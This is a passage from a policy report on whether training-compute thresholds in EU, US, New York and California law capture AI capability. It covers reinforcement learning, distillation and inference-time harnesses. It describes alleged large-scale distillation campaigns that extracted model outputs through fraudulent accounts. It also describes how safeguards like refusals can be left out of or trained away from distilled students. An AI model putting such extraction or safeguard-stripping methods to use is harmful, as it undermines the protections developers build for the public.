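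GPT-5 complicates the use of compute thresholds to identify the most advanced models. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, but their data end in March 2025, five months before GPT-5's release. Epoch AI adds that the models trained with the most compute are often not the best. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and did not clearly beat its rivals.

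GPT-4.5 was well above the European threshold on any of these estimates. If GPT-5 was typical of leading models, it probably was too, and the mistaken ranking would not change its legal class. The Joint Research Centre's experts advised a higher threshold of 10^26, which would probably have covered GPT-4.5 but might have missed GPT-5, the better model.

### What happened with GPT-6

Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, because post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and any further large increase would then noticeably raise the total. OpenAI was also about to start using much larger data centres. Epoch AI acknowledged that a shortage of pre-training text or good reinforcement learning environments might make the forecast wrong.

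The forecast appears to have been right. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing it as the first run on that many. Neither statement gives the number of operations or the length of the run. Astra's chips are newer and faster than the H100. At the H100's speed and the Commission's 50% utilisation, 100,000 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days, or in almost four months at 10% utilisation, which is plausible for reinforcement learning.

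The division of Astra's compute between stages is also unknown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment research together. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra made large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, including a rise from 22.4% to 64.6% on a set of scientific computing tasks. Sol scored 94.6% and Astra 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, where o1's 77% once stood out, so the benchmark no longer separates the leading models. OpenAI increased several inputs at once, so these results cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

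Axios also reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI trained with significant supervision from other models. Under the Commission's rules, the compute used to run the supervising models would seem to count toward Astra's training compute, but the compute used to train them might not.

### How expensive further gains are

Ord's main argument is that reinforcement learning will soon stop producing large gains from little extra compute, because those gains depended on starting from almost none. His evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing accuracy on AIME problems across a hundredfold increase in compute. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% when the increase went into thinking time, and from about 33% to 66% when it went into reinforcement learning. The slope for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take a 10,000-fold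 increase in compute.

Data from o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, fit this. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased by four orders of magnitude, from o1's earliest training to the end of o3's. OpenAI used roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3 on two other benchmarks, which would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

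A plausible reason for the poor return is that a model gets a correction for every token it predicts in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get a single grade. Ord estimates that a model receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation from reinforcement learning as from pre-training.

How much scaling up reinforcement learning adds to total training compute depends on how much compute it already uses relative to pre-training. If it uses r times as much, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10r) / (1 + r). The table below applies this formula to a pre-training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

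| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pre-training | Total training compute | Effect on the total of ten times more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 6.6 × 10^24 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 3.6 × 10^25 | 9.2 times |

In late 2025 Ord estimated that developers had already scaled reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of a run. Another millionfold increase would cost a million times as much, which developers could not afford. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, after which further progress from scaling reinforcement learning would no longer be cheap.

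Even on Ord's figures, a developer can add a lot of reinforcement learning before reaching the European threshold. With a V3-sized base model, total compute reaches 10^25 only when reinforcement learning has used twice as much compute as pre-training. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pre-training compute, that is a 200-fold increase. At Ord's rate of about 15 points per tenfold increase, it would add roughly 35 points on a test like AIME before the developer had to notify anyone.

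Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with Ord that, on tasks a model can already sometimes solve, improving results through longer thinking often takes less compute than more reinforcement learning. But it says there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and it expects that developers have made the method considerably more efficient since o1 and o3. It also says reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks it could not solve before, however long it thought. Ord's evidence is narrow, consisting largely of curves that one company published, with most of the detail from a single mathematics competition.

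Ord and Epoch AI also differ on how reinforcement learning compares with pre-training. Drawing on two older studies, one of them about board games, Ord estimates that a 100-fold increase in pre-training is worth a 1,000-fold increase in thinking time, and therefore a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Ten times more reinforcement learning would then be worth only about 2.2 times more pre-training. Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5 assumed it was worth at least ten times more pre-training. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because Epoch AI was describing the technique's first months, when the reinforcement learning stage was tiny, and Ord was describing the longer run, but nobody outside the companies has the training curves that would settle the question.

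### When the total regains its meaning

As reinforcement learning compute grows from 1% of pre-training compute to parity, total compute only doubles while ability rises a great deal, so a threshold on the total captures almost none of the change. After parity, further growth in reinforcement learning raises the total substantially. If gains from the two stages simply add up and Ord's exchange rate is right, a developer with a fixed budget does best by spending about a quarter of it on reinforcement learning. If a tenfold increase in either stage is instead worth the same, the best share is half. In both cases the best share stays the same as the budget grows, so further gains require a larger total, and the total becomes a usable proxy again.

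Some developers may already have reached that point. Ord cites a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 that suggests the company used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. *RL environments and RL for science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes laboratories as intensely focused on scaling reinforcement learning and attributes the major recent gains to it. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes coding software, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the base model. This is weak evidence because it comes from the blog of a company with services to sell.

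Firms that spend this much on reinforcement learning must either expect better returns than Ord does or value the savings from shorter answers. There is no reliable current figure for reinforcement learning's share of training compute at any of the largest developers. An outsider who knows only a model's total training compute therefore cannot tell whether reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as pre-training, with large gains still available for little extra compute, or just as much, with those gains already used up.

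If Epoch AI's tenfold saving is roughly right, a developer can now use about 1.1 × 10^24 operations to match a model trained with 10^25 operations without these methods. A lawmaker who wants the threshold to track a fixed level of capability would have to lower it by about that factor. This saving overlaps with the faster yearly rates of algorithmic progress given earlier, some of which include post-training, so the two should not be multiplied together.

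Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind doubt that adjusting the compute threshold is enough. They argue that regulators could simply update it periodically if developers had only become better at pre-training. But the training stages also affect each other, since reinforcement learning may do more for a strong base model or with a good reward model, and these interactions are poorly understood. This objection applies most strongly while developers are still changing how they divide compute between the stages, as they were in 2025, and would weaken if the industry settled on similar proportions.

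### Two rules for further training

Regulators also need to decide how much extra training matters legally. Two rules set the boundary at different shares of the original compute.

The American order did not say whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes counting it only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, either at once or added up over several rounds. The rule is meant to cover developers who keep a model below the threshold and then continue training it as "fine-tuning", but not the ordinary adjustments that thousands of people make to open-weight models, which typically take less than 1% of the original compute.

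The 15% comes from the Chinchilla data. Test loss there varies by about 1% by chance, so an improvement of about 2% is large enough to be confident that it is real. If loss falls with compute to the power 0.15, the increase needed is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4% more compute, which Pistillo and Villalobos round up. They treat this as the smallest addition that creates a detectable new capability.

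The European Commission's threshold of one third of the original model's compute determines when a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties. The Commission expects a change of that size to alter the model's abilities or risks in ways the original provider could not foresee. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. The threshold does not apply to further training by the original provider, whose extra compute counts toward the model's total.

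The table applies both rules to reinforcement learning on a base model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, the same as V3. The 15% threshold is about 5 × 10^23 operations, and the one-third threshold is 1.1 × 10^24.

| Reinforcement learning | Operations added | Over 15% | Over one third | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the base | 3.3 × 10^23 | no | no | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 20% | 6.6 × 10^23 | yes | no | 4.0 × 10^24 |
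| 40% | 1.3 × 10^24 | yes | yes | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 210% | 6.9 × 10^24 | yes | yes | 1.02 × 10^25 |

The second row shows R1-Zero, using the estimate that its extra training took a fifth of the base model's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would add those 6.6 × 10^23 operations to the total, but it would still be only 40% of the European threshold. DeepSeek would have nothing to notify under the Commission's rules either. If another company had done the same training on V3, it would not have become a provider, although the model's score on AIME 2024 had risen from 10% to 71%.

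Both rules assume that adding a larger share of compute produces a larger change in ability. Pistillo and Villalobos derived their figure from pre-training, where 14.4% more compute lowers loss by 2%. If the guess about o1 is right, OpenAI added less than 10% and the score on GPQA Diamond rose 29 points, so Pistillo and Villalobos's rule would not have counted that training. They mention one fine-tuning method that greatly improved a model using 0.1 to 1% of its pre-training compute. They treat such cases as exceptions, but reasoning training has made them common.

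If a company does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the European rule sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a model in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. Had DeepSeek published nothing about V3, the threshold could have fallen to 3.3 × 10^22 operations. The same reinforcement learning would then have exceeded it twentyfold, and the other company would have owed the basic duties of a provider.

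## Distilled models: capability copied from a larger model

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because a model has to find good answers by trial and error. Once one model has found them, a developer can use distillation to train another on its answers with far fewer operations. The European count leaves out the first model's training, so the second can be much more capable than one would expect from its own compute total.

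### Copying probabilities and copying text

Each time a language model predicts the next token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the form of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. At each position, training reduces

L = −Σ p_i × ln q_i

where p_i is the teacher's probability for token i, q_i is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Ordinary pre-training uses the same formula, except that p_i is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Australia is". A web page shows only that "Canberra" comes next. A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 2%, and those numbers also contain information about which wrong answers are plausible. The student therefore usually learns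 more from each token than it would from raw text.

This method requires the teacher's full probabilities or the raw scores behind them, called logits. In practice that mostly limits a developer to its own models and open-weight ones. Training on text the teacher wrote requires only a customer account. The training data no longer includes the probabilities of the tokens the teacher didn't choose, but the developer can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out.

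### Three separate costs

Epoch AI identifies three places where distillation uses compute: training the teacher, running it to produce its outputs, and training the student. The cost of running the teacher depends heavily on the method. If the teacher processes all of the student's training text, then by the estimates used earlier

running the teacher ≈ 2 × N_T × D and training the student ≈ 6 × N_S × D,

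where N_T and N_S are the active parameters of the teacher and the student, and D is the number of tokens. A student with 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train. Running a teacher ten times its size over the same text takes 1.1 × 10^25, more than three times as much. The European exemption covers only the training of a teacher, so the general rule would seem to count the cost of running it, and this student would be over the line. If a developer trains both models together on the same text, however, the predictions that the teacher makes for its own training can also serve the student, and most of the extra cost disappears.

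Training on text written by a larger model can take far less compute. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples written by the company's most powerful model. If each example had 10,000 tokens, the set would contain 8 billion. Even a student as large as DeepSeek-V3 could train on that with about 1.8 × 10^21 operations, or 0.05% of V3's pre-training compute. A company that trained another developer's open-weight model this way would be far below the one-third threshold at which European rules treat a modifier as a provider.

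### DistilBERT, phi-4 and Llama 4

DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of BERT's training compute. Both models were tiny by current standards, so no threshold would have applied to either. The 3% excludes BERT's own training, so the saving depends on BERT already existing. A developer starting from nothing would have needed about 103% of BERT's training compute for the first distilled model and about 3% more for each one after that.

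According to Epoch AI, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 accounted for about a quarter of its pre-training compute budget, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. The data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model. The European rule counts the operations used to generate private training data, but these can be hard to estimate when the data comes from another company's model. A developer who buys text from a closed model knows how many tokens it bought but usually not how many parameters were active in producing them, so it may be unable to estimate the compute within the Commission's 30% margin.

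Meta trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from the larger Behemoth. According to Epoch AI, the mid-sized model, Maverick, was "codistilled", meaning that it learned from Behemoth during pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that training Behemoth took about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly five times the European threshold, and none of them would count toward the smaller models' totals in Europe. Meta had a commercial reason to distill, since smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. Leading developers now do this routinely, so a model's counted compute commonly leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, whether or not the developer means to avoid a threshold.

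### How much compute reuse saves

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed for a given ability by up to about a factor of ten, though the evidence they collected varies in quality. They include two reinforcement learning methods related to distillation. In kickstarting, a new agent learns from trained agents but may go on to surpass them. Reincarnation uses earlier agents to shorten the training of a new one.

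| Case | Reported saving | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|
| Orca, 13 billion parameters | 10 times less compute | a student with its much larger teacher, ChatGPT |
| MiniMA | 50 times less compute | a student with its teacher, Llama 2 7B |
| Best students in the MiniLLM experiments | 60% less compute | distilled and ordinary models with equal performance |
| Kickstarted agents | 9.6 times fewer steps | agents reaching the same performance |
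| Reincarnated agents | 10 to 15 times less compute to match, 2 to 5 times less to surpass | a new agent with an earlier one |

Only the third row directly measures what a regulator needs for language models, and its 60% saving is a factor of 2.5. The Orca and MiniMA rows compare a student with a teacher that may well be more capable, in which case part of the saving comes from the student's lower capability. The agents in the last two rows learned specific tasks by reinforcement, which differs considerably from training a general language model. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure savings. A factor of ten is best read as an upper figure for full-sized language models, though perhaps not for narrow skills such as mathematics.

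Model expansion saves less compute. A developer copies the parameters of a small trained model into part of a larger one, adds new parameters and continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20 to 76%, depending on the technique. The top figure comes from an image model, while the same method saved 39% on BERT and 60% on a small GPT model. If these savings carried over to large models, a run of just under 10^25 operations could match a from-scratch run of 1.25 × 10^25 to 4.2 × 10^25.

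They propose two ways to deal with distilled models. One is to cover any student whose teacher is above the threshold, regardless of the student's own training compute. The other is to lower the threshold whenever a developer reuses a model, to 10^24 operations in Europe and 10^25 in the United States, to reflect the expected saving in compute. For grown models, they suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^24 in Europe, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious.

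The lower threshold for distilled models seemed manageable at the end of 2024, because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model with more than 10^24 operations. But it treats distillation as an exception. If most new models learn partly from other models' outputs, the tenfold reduction applies to nearly every developer. The lower threshold would cover DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which suits the aim of catching every model above a fixed level of capability but would overload a regulator interested only in the frontier.

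### What the laws count

When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote their paper, the AI Act did not address reuse. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have since settled part of the question by leaving out the compute used to train the teacher and counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data. The Commission also counts the compute behind any weights a developer starts from, so developers can't use model expansion to split one large run into two smaller ones. But the count doesn't adjust for the compute that expansion saves. A model grown with 9 × 10^24 operations stays below the threshold even if it performs like one trained from scratch with twice as many.

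New York initially tried to account for the teacher's contribution. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model, if the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. That amount buys about 7 × 10^24 operations at Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices, and about 3 × 10^24 at DeepSeek-V3's actual cost per operation. The clause would have covered students trained with less than a tenth of the compute that the main definition required.

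The bill defined distillation broadly enough to include both copied probabilities and copied text, but only when the student was smaller than the teacher and had "similar or equivalent capabilities". A student with half its teacher's skills might not have counted. The duties also applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models. A newcomer that distilled another company's model for $6 million would have made a frontier model but owed none of those duties. The clause therefore mainly covered smaller models from companies already subject to the bill, such as students of their own flagship models.

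According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, amendments in March 2026 removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost floor and adopted California's language. California's definition, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, counts the compute used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model, but it does not mention the teacher models used in distillation.

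| Operations used for | European Union | New York, 2025 bill | California, and New York since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | counted | counted | counted |
| Training the teacher | not counted | not counted, but a frontier teacher could bring the student in | not mentioned |
| Generating private training text | counted | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Training weights the student starts from | counted | not mentioned | counted |

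The Center for Data Innovation describes other ways to get a capable model with little new training, including pruning, which removes the parameters that matter least, and quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer digits. It proposes that the federal government write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would cover a distilled model directly, but it would depend on tests that regulators can run only after the model exists.

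### What American developers alleged in 2026

In 2026, American laboratories complained that rivals were copying their models without permission. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the abilities of its Claude models. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it alleged more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

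Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes one campaign to Moonshot because details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It attributes over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools, to MiniMax. Anthropic says it watched the MiniMax campaign while MiniMax was still training its model, and that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

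OpenAI and Google published their own reports, which Toner (2026) cites in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators alleging that Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Anthropic's models through about 25,000 accounts (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*, 2026). By September, Anthropic was alleging that five Chinese firms had sent more than 180 million messages over five months.

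These claims come from a company that competes with the firms it accuses and wants Congress to outlaw the practice, and outsiders can't check the account records. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, doubts that the campaigns mattered much. He thinks most distillation is benign, often just using one model to clean up data for another, and that the effect of the February campaigns was very mixed. He also acknowledges that nobody knows how much the laboratories used Claude outside those campaigns.

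Training on these messages would add little to a model's compute count, taking the figures at face value. If each of the 180 million messages yielded 2,000 tokens, they would total 360 billion tokens, about 2.4% of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. Training a V3-sized model on all of them would take about 8 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the European threshold.

US policymakers have responded by trying to restrict access to teacher models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously advanced a bill against model extraction, and a White House memorandum designated foreign distillation campaigns a national security threat. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill in principle but objects that it defines extraction too broadly because it relies on violations of companies' terms of service. The White House also wants to protect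 legitimate distillation. LawAI reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, called it a "vital part" of creating open models.

### The estimate that following is worth half the lag

How much the copying matters depends on how far behind Chinese developers would be without it. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated that China was 6 to 7 months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely.

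The smaller figure is based on Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The larger one builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP starts from an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what Chinese firms rent abroad. It uses the past relationship between compute and capability to convert that advantage into a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates from limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1, that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that lead.

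The conversion to 13 months agrees with the rates given earlier in this report. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, and the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute is 13.4 months behind. Recovering half of that lag is equivalent to multiplying compute by the square root of 16, or four. This falls between the 2.5-fold figure from the MiniLLM experiments and the tenfold figure from Pistillo and Villalobos. For a threshold, it would mean that a developer who follows closely can get from 10^25 operations roughly what an isolated developer would get from 4 × 10^25.

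According to ChinaTalk, the true benefit is somewhat larger than 6.5 months because distillation is only one part of "drafting", its term for the ways followers gain from trailing the leaders. Followers can also adopt efficiency methods that the leaders have already proven, and buy training data and reinforcement learning environments months later at a fraction of the price. They learn from published research and informal talk, and sometimes from stolen secrets or model weights. Access to American chips also helps, though ChinaTalk treats it as a separate problem.

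The estimate is uncertain, partly because the starting lag depends on the test. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, the lag is eight to ten months on private benchmarks. ChinaTalk would also add about two months to the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models internal before release. If the real lag is nine months and compute alone accounts for a 13-month lag, drafting explains only the four-month difference. The 13 months may also be too low, because the yearly gain from better methods already includes methods that spread from the leaders to everyone else, and a country cut off from those methods would improve more slowly.

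A better test of how much distillation helps may be under way, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and screen for extraction attempts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If distillation saves followers six months and the defences hold, the gap should widen noticeably. Tom's Hardware reports estimates that it may grow to about nine months, from three to six, but tighter control of rented chips would contribute to that too, so the cause will be hard to isolate. The defences are also incomplete, because customers can still see the code Claude writes and the commands it runs, and a follower can check copied code by running tests.

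### Does every strong student need a teacher above the line?

A defender of compute thresholds could answer that distillation requires a teacher model that already has the ability. Training the teacher will exceed the threshold, so regulators will know about the ability before any student has it.

This holds up fairly well as a claim about the frontier. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. The newsletter AI Under Heaven reported that one reason was his view that copying Claude can keep closing the gap but will hardly let a company get ahead. A White House memorandum of April 2026 went further, stating that models from unauthorised distillation do not reproduce the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently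 true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. A student model can also learn from several teachers. The kickstarted agents that Pistillo and Villalobos cite learned from several specialists and performed 42% better than an agent trained from scratch.

The answer is much weaker if the aim is to catch a fixed level of dangerous ability, because a student only has to match that ability, and its teacher need not be above the threshold. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, took an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations in total. Both the model that wrote the 800,000 examples and the small model that learned from them could stay below the European threshold. As methods improve, more teachers will fall below it.

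Even when the teacher is above the threshold, the regulator may not know about it. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, which a developer trains above the threshold, never releases, and uses only to produce a student that stays below it. Whether this works depends on how thoroughly authorities verify compute reports and whether they look at models that companies use only internally. A regulator who knows about the teacher can at least use its test results as a warning of what students may be able to do some months later. But the duties to test, secure and report fall on the teacher's provider, which in the cases Anthropic alleges is not the company releasing the student.

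### Why safeguards need not come along

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief, describes distillation as transferring capabilities with "minimal performance loss". Safeguards transfer much less reliably, because many of them are not in the text that the student model learns from. A company that sells access to a model can screen requests with separate classifiers, suspend accounts and keep logs, and none of this appears in the model's answers. Post-training also teaches the model to refuse some requests. A student would learn to refuse too if its training data contained refusals, but its developer can leave those examples out, and has a reason to if it wants only coding or mathematics. The developer may then add its own safeguards or release the student without any. If it publishes the parameters, users can train any safeguards away.

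The teacher's refusals limit what a distiller can copy. If the teacher won't explain how to make a pathogen, the student can only learn that from its own pre-training or from another teacher. General skills, such as planning a long task, finding errors in a program or reasoning through a technical problem, transfer easily. These may be most of what matters for cyberattacks because, as ChinaTalk points out, writing an exploit is ordinary coding aimed at someone else's system.

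## o3 and GPT-6 Astra: compute and tools added when the model is used

Distillation gives a model ability that its own training compute doesn't reflect. Users can add more after training by letting the model think longer, having it try many times or connecting it to better software. These additions don't change the legal count of training compute, so the model stays on the same side of the threshold however capable it becomes in use.

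### How a finished model gets better

At two operations per active parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token. A task that runs to 50 million tokens would use about 3.7 × 10^18 operations, roughly a millionth of V3's pre-training. A user can use a thousand times as much compute on one problem as on another, and the total is still tiny compared with training.

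*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways to spend the extra compute. Sequential scaling lengthens a single chain of reasoning, which mainly helps models trained with reinforcement learning to use long chains, such as o1 and R1. Parallel scaling runs many separate attempts and picks one answer, either by checking the attempts (best-of-N) or by taking the most common answer (majority voting).

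If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent and a checker always recognises a correct one, the chance of solving the problem in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 51% chance of at least one success in 14 independent attempts and a 95% chance in 60. The actual gains are smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Without a way to check answers, choosing the most common one would usually fail, because the correct answer appears only one time in twenty. Repetition therefore helps most when software can check the result, for example by running a program's tests or seeing whether an exploit opens the target system.

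The other source of ability is the harness, the software that feeds a model its input, stores the history of its work and runs tools for it. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind give the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude a much stronger programmer by connecting it to tools and databases. They attribute the improvement to design choices that required no additional training compute.

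### o3: the same model at two prices

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of abstract puzzles that tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 semi-private puzzles, using two compute settings that OpenAI requested. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the results.

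| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Minutes per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | 1.3 | $26 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | 13.8 | $4,560 |

Attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Using about 172 times as much compute roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%, which added about five percentage points to the score for each tenfold increase in compute. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, presumed that an evaluator model guided the search, but OpenAI had not explained how the system chose its answers.

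The dollar figures are uncertain. ARC Prize first estimated that the high setting cost about $3,000 a puzzle, then in 2025 raised its estimate to possibly $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The $4,560 figure uses the later price of o3-pro. The estimates changed with guesses about what OpenAI would charge per token, so the ratio between the two settings is more reliable than either price.

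Extra compute at test time did not create the underlying ability. GPT-4o, without o3's reasoning training, had scored 5% on the benchmark, and Chollet wrote that "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." OpenAI also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, which scored 41% at a low setting and 53% at a medium one, as The Decoder reported. A regulator who tested the preview only with six attempts per puzzle would have seen it fail 24.3% of the puzzles, although it could solve about half of those with more compute.

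### Astra: the same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version of the test, replaces static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. Scores depend on how few actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, these features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here.

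| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,100 | about $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $40,700 | about $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,200 | about $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $49,800 | about $23,500 |

At every level of reasoning effort, the higher-scoring harness also cost less to run. Across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore comes from how the software manages the model's memory, not from any known increase in compute. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than its best result in the Standard harness.

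OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the mechanism two months earlier. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its finding.

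Comparisons that ignore the harness can mislead. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting patrols, plus one to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

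The harness is harder to regulate by law than extra thinking time. A regulator could in principle count the operations a user spends on a task, but in Astra's case that count would have fallen as ability rose. Users also don't need a laboratory to get the better harness, because OpenAI offers both settings to its API customers. An evaluator who tests a model for dangerous abilities in a plain harness may therefore underestimate what the public can do with it.

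### How much training compute can inference replace?

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report for Epoch AI, is the usual source for estimates of how much inference compute can replace training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos restate these estimates for lawyers in powers of ten above a baseline they call compute-optimal. Using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can usually replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute, after which ability levels off. In mathematics and coding, ability keeps improving for longer, and 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

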